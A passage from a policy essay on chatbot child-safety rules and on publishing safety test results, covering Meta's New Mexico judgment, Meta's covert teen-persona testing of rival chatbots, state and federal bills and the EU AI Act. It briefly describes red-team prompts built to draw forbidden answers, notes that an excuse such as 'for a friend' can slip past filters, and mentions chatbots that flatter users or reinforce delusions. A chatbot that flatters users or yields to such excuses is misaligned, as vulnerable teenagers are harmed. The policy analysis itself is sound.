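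The reports were also hard to find. A user of the app had to open a menu, choose "help" and then find the community guidelines, and nothing at sign-up linked to them. A parent is most likely to read a chatbot's test record while linking her child's account, so that would be a good time for an operator to show it.

The judgment requires Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. For five years, Meta must file public compliance reports in the court case every June and December. The reporting rule requires "status and progress" on each measure but doesn't mention failure rates, so Meta could describe a new classifier without revealing how often it works. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, and Meta plans to appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

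Fortune (2026) reported that the state had also asked for an independent, court-appointed monitor, paid for by Meta, to investigate the company's internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish regular findings. Such a monitor could report the failure rates that a company leaves out.

### Tests of other companies' chatbots

Meta also has results on its competitors. It had hundreds of contractors pretend to be teenagers and send messages about suicide, drugs and sex to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, according to a WIRED investigation cited in Constantin's *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (2026). In a single round in August 2025, they sent more than 45,000 prompts without the tested companies' knowledge, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. The contractors copied the replies into spreadsheets.

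That one round was more than ten times as large as Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens. Meta called the work responsible and standard for the industry, and said it doesn't train its own models on the results. The prompts were often designed to get answers that the chatbots should have refused, so the results wouldn't show how often ordinary teenagers get such answers. The results could still have helped parents compare the three products if Meta had published them with its methods.

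One objection to relying on a company's tests of its rivals is that it could choose prompts that make them look bad. An independent body could instead collect prompts from each company, select a common set and publish the results for every company's products. If competitors are already testing one another on this scale, the cost of running the conversations is not much of an obstacle to such a comparison.

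### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Many chatbot laws described as transparency laws require only a label. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of 12 states. All 12 require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Some also require operators to publish that procedure.

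A label identifying the chatbot as an AI can matter to a lonely user who has begun to think of it as a person, but an operator can display one without testing any other safety measure. A published crisis procedure is more informative, although it doesn't show how often the procedure is followed.

Publishing test results isn't among the four common principles that Tobey and colleagues found in these laws. Colorado comes closest to giving operators a reason to keep good records. Its attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 for deciding whether a company's protections for minors were reasonable. The state would consider how effectively the company had tested and monitored its chatbot, and whether it had documented that work. Companies would keep these records for a possible investigation rather than for the public. The public comment period on the rules ended on 26 October.

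As introduced, two bills in Congress would set safety requirements for chatbots but wouldn't make companies publish how often their protections fail. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to state regularly that they aren't human. The SAFE BOTS Act, a House bill from December 2025, would require notices, crisis information and suggestions to take breaks.

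A law's definition of a covered chatbot can matter more than its list of duties, because an exempt product has no disclosure requirements at all. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products, and that Google was pushing for loopholes in laws it was helping to draft. Lawmakers do need some of what companies know about their products, and OpenAI also helped shape California's law. But if a law covered companion apps and left out a general assistant with a billion users, the assistant's maker would not have to disclose anything about it under that law, however good the reporting format was.

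### Laws and proposals that go further

The table compares measures by what companies would have to disclose about their tests. It includes the 12 state laws to show how disclosing test results differs from other kinds of disclosure.

| Measure | What it discloses about tests | Who sees it | When | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general letter | Whatever outside testers find | Everyone | When the testers publish | A request |
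| California's SB 53 | Summaries of tests for catastrophic risks | Everyone | On release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Everyone | On release | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Detailed results and methods for the largest risks | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary | By release, then in updates | In force; the code is voluntary |
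| SAFE KIDS Act | Findings of a yearly audit that includes test conversations | The FTC; summaries for everyone else | Within 90 days for the FTC, and 180 for the public | Proposed |
| 12 state companion chatbot laws | Usually nothing beyond a crisis procedure | Everyone, where publication is required | While the chatbot is on offer | Three in effect, nine from 2027 |

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Character.AI, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They wanted the companies to let academic and civil society groups test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. None of the laws in the table gives testers that freedom. But the letter didn't set a format for results. Ignoring it also broke no law, so the attorneys general would have to sue under existing consumer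 protection laws, as New Mexico did.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are legally binding but cover the wrong risks for this purpose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice to 1,000 teenagers in separate conversations could do much more harm in total, but not in a single incident. SB 53 does have a good rule on secrecy that lawmakers could copy for chatbot tests. A company that removes sensitive material from a published document must keep the full version for five years and, where it safely can, describe what it removed and why.

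The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep documentation of how they tested their general-purpose models, including the results, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the code of practice also send the office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only where it is needed to deal with the risks. The main risks the code covers include chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes manipulation mainly in terms of large populations and powerful decision-makers, so a chatbot that encourages one teenager to depend on it fits that description poorly.

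### The SAFE KIDS Act

The closest federal proposal to SB 1119 is the *SAFE KIDS Act* (S. 4855), which US Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced in 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill has stronger testing requirements than California's law. Every operator would need an independent audit each year, and the auditor would have to use controlled accounts to test what the chatbot says. The FTC would set standards for red-teaming. Auditors couldn't use real children's conversations, but they could use anonymised totals to judge how well the protections work. Operators would also have to publish the risks to children they had identified.

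The public could wait up to 180 days after an audit for a summary of the results. The operator would have 90 days to send the report to the FTC and another 90 to publish a summary on its website. The FTC would put its own short summary in a public registry within 90 days of receiving the report. If a chatbot had a major update every ten weeks, as GPT-4o once did, it could have changed twice by the time a parent read either summary. The bill doesn't require either summary to state the version, the number of tests or the failure rate, although the FTC could add items to the full report.

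Approved researchers would get anonymised, combined data, on condition that they didn't try to identify any operator. They could find, for example, that a quarter of chatbots miss most crisis referrals, but not which ones. The condition protects companies more than children, because a child's conversation can stay private even if the operator is named.

Another provision could weaken the audits by letting the FTC accept an audit under a comparable state law in place of the federal one. If the FTC accepted SB 1119's audits, an operator could satisfy the federal law with an audit in which nobody talked to the chatbot. The FTC could avoid this by accepting only state audits that include test conversations.

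The bill's rules on paying auditors also create a problem. Operators must pay for the audit, but the auditor can't have received money from any chatbot company in the past three years and must promise not to accept any during the audit. Taken literally, these rules would prevent an operator from ever paying its auditor directly during the work, and an auditor who had been paid for one audit would have to wait three years before doing another. Congress could solve this by having operators pay into a fund that the FTC controls. Otherwise, very few people might be legally able to do the audits.

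### What should stay confidential

Publishing everything about the tests could expose a company's trade secrets, compromise users' privacy, and show people how to get around the safeguards. These risks come from particular kinds of material, so a law could specify a different audience for each kind.

| Material | Who should see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test records like Juniper's | Everyone | They show how well a measure works but not how to defeat it |
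| Prompts and transcripts with invented users | Approved researchers, then everyone once the prompts are retired | Others can check the grading |
| Exact filter settings and failed tests of unreleased versions | The regulator | They could help evaders or punish careful testing |
| Real users' conversations | Nobody outside, except in legal proceedings | Removing names may not make them anonymous |

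The hardest of these problems is that disclosure can help people evade safety measures. Readers can't do much with the knowledge that a filter misses 2% of dangerous messages. But if the operator adds that it misses 40% of messages that claim to be "for a friend", readers learn which excuse to use. Researchers and rival companies would also benefit from knowing this, so secrecy has a drawback too. The operator could tell them immediately, fix the weakness and then publish the details, as software companies often do with security flaws.

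Under STREAM, a company gives the details it keeps secret to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body in its report. For Juniper, the statement might confirm that the 1,000 scenarios were drawn at random from the larger collection and included both direct and indirect signs of suicidal intent. Readers wouldn't see the scenarios, but they would no longer depend on Fernway's word alone.

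Privacy is easier to protect in test results than in usage data, because the teenagers in the tests are invented. Counts from real accounts might identify a child, for example if an operator reported that one linked account at a small school triggered a suicide alert last week. Operators can avoid this by publishing national totals and leaving out very small groups.

Publishing the test records gives journalists and researchers a chance to notice what a regulator has missed. Some people would instead give the detailed results to a regulator and publish only a short version. A regulator can demand missing information, compare companies and act on what it finds, and most parents wouldn't read the details. But confidential results help only if the regulator has the staff and the will to use them. New York City's officials missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found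 in employers' published hiring audits. If those audits had been confidential, the city might have been the only body able to check them.

### Whether disclosure would discourage testing

The best argument against compulsory publication is that companies might test less. Meta tested an unreleased product and found failures, and an opposing expert then cited the results in court. That experience would give any company's lawyers a reason to recommend less testing, because a company that had never run the tests would have had no results to hand over.

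Some laws may add to this incentive. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. An internal test that produced such an interaction would be strong evidence that the company could foresee it. A cautious company might therefore choose not to test, although a court could still decide that it should have known what the chatbot could do.

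Lawmakers can reduce the problem by treating released and unreleased versions differently. A company would publish the results for every version it releases. It would give the regulator the results for unreleased versions, along with a count of all the tests it ran, so that it couldn't keep testing until it got a good score. A company that found a failure and fixed it before launch would then have little to fear from bad publicity. The law could still let courts demand the unpublished results when someone had been hurt, because a company that knew about a failure and launched anyway shouldn't be able to hide it.

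A company could also respond by running very small tests. If a chatbot fails in 2% of conversations, a test of 30 conversations has about a 55% chance of finding no failures. The company could then publish a failure rate of 0% and look better than Fernway, which found 20 failures in 1,000 conversations.

Requiring a minimum number of tests would prevent this, but so would requiring companies to lead with the highest failure rate that their results can't rule out. Under that rule, the company with 30 clean conversations would have to publish "up to about 10%", and Fernway could publish "up to about 3%". More testing would usually lower a safe chatbot's headline figure, so its operator would have a reason to run more conversations.
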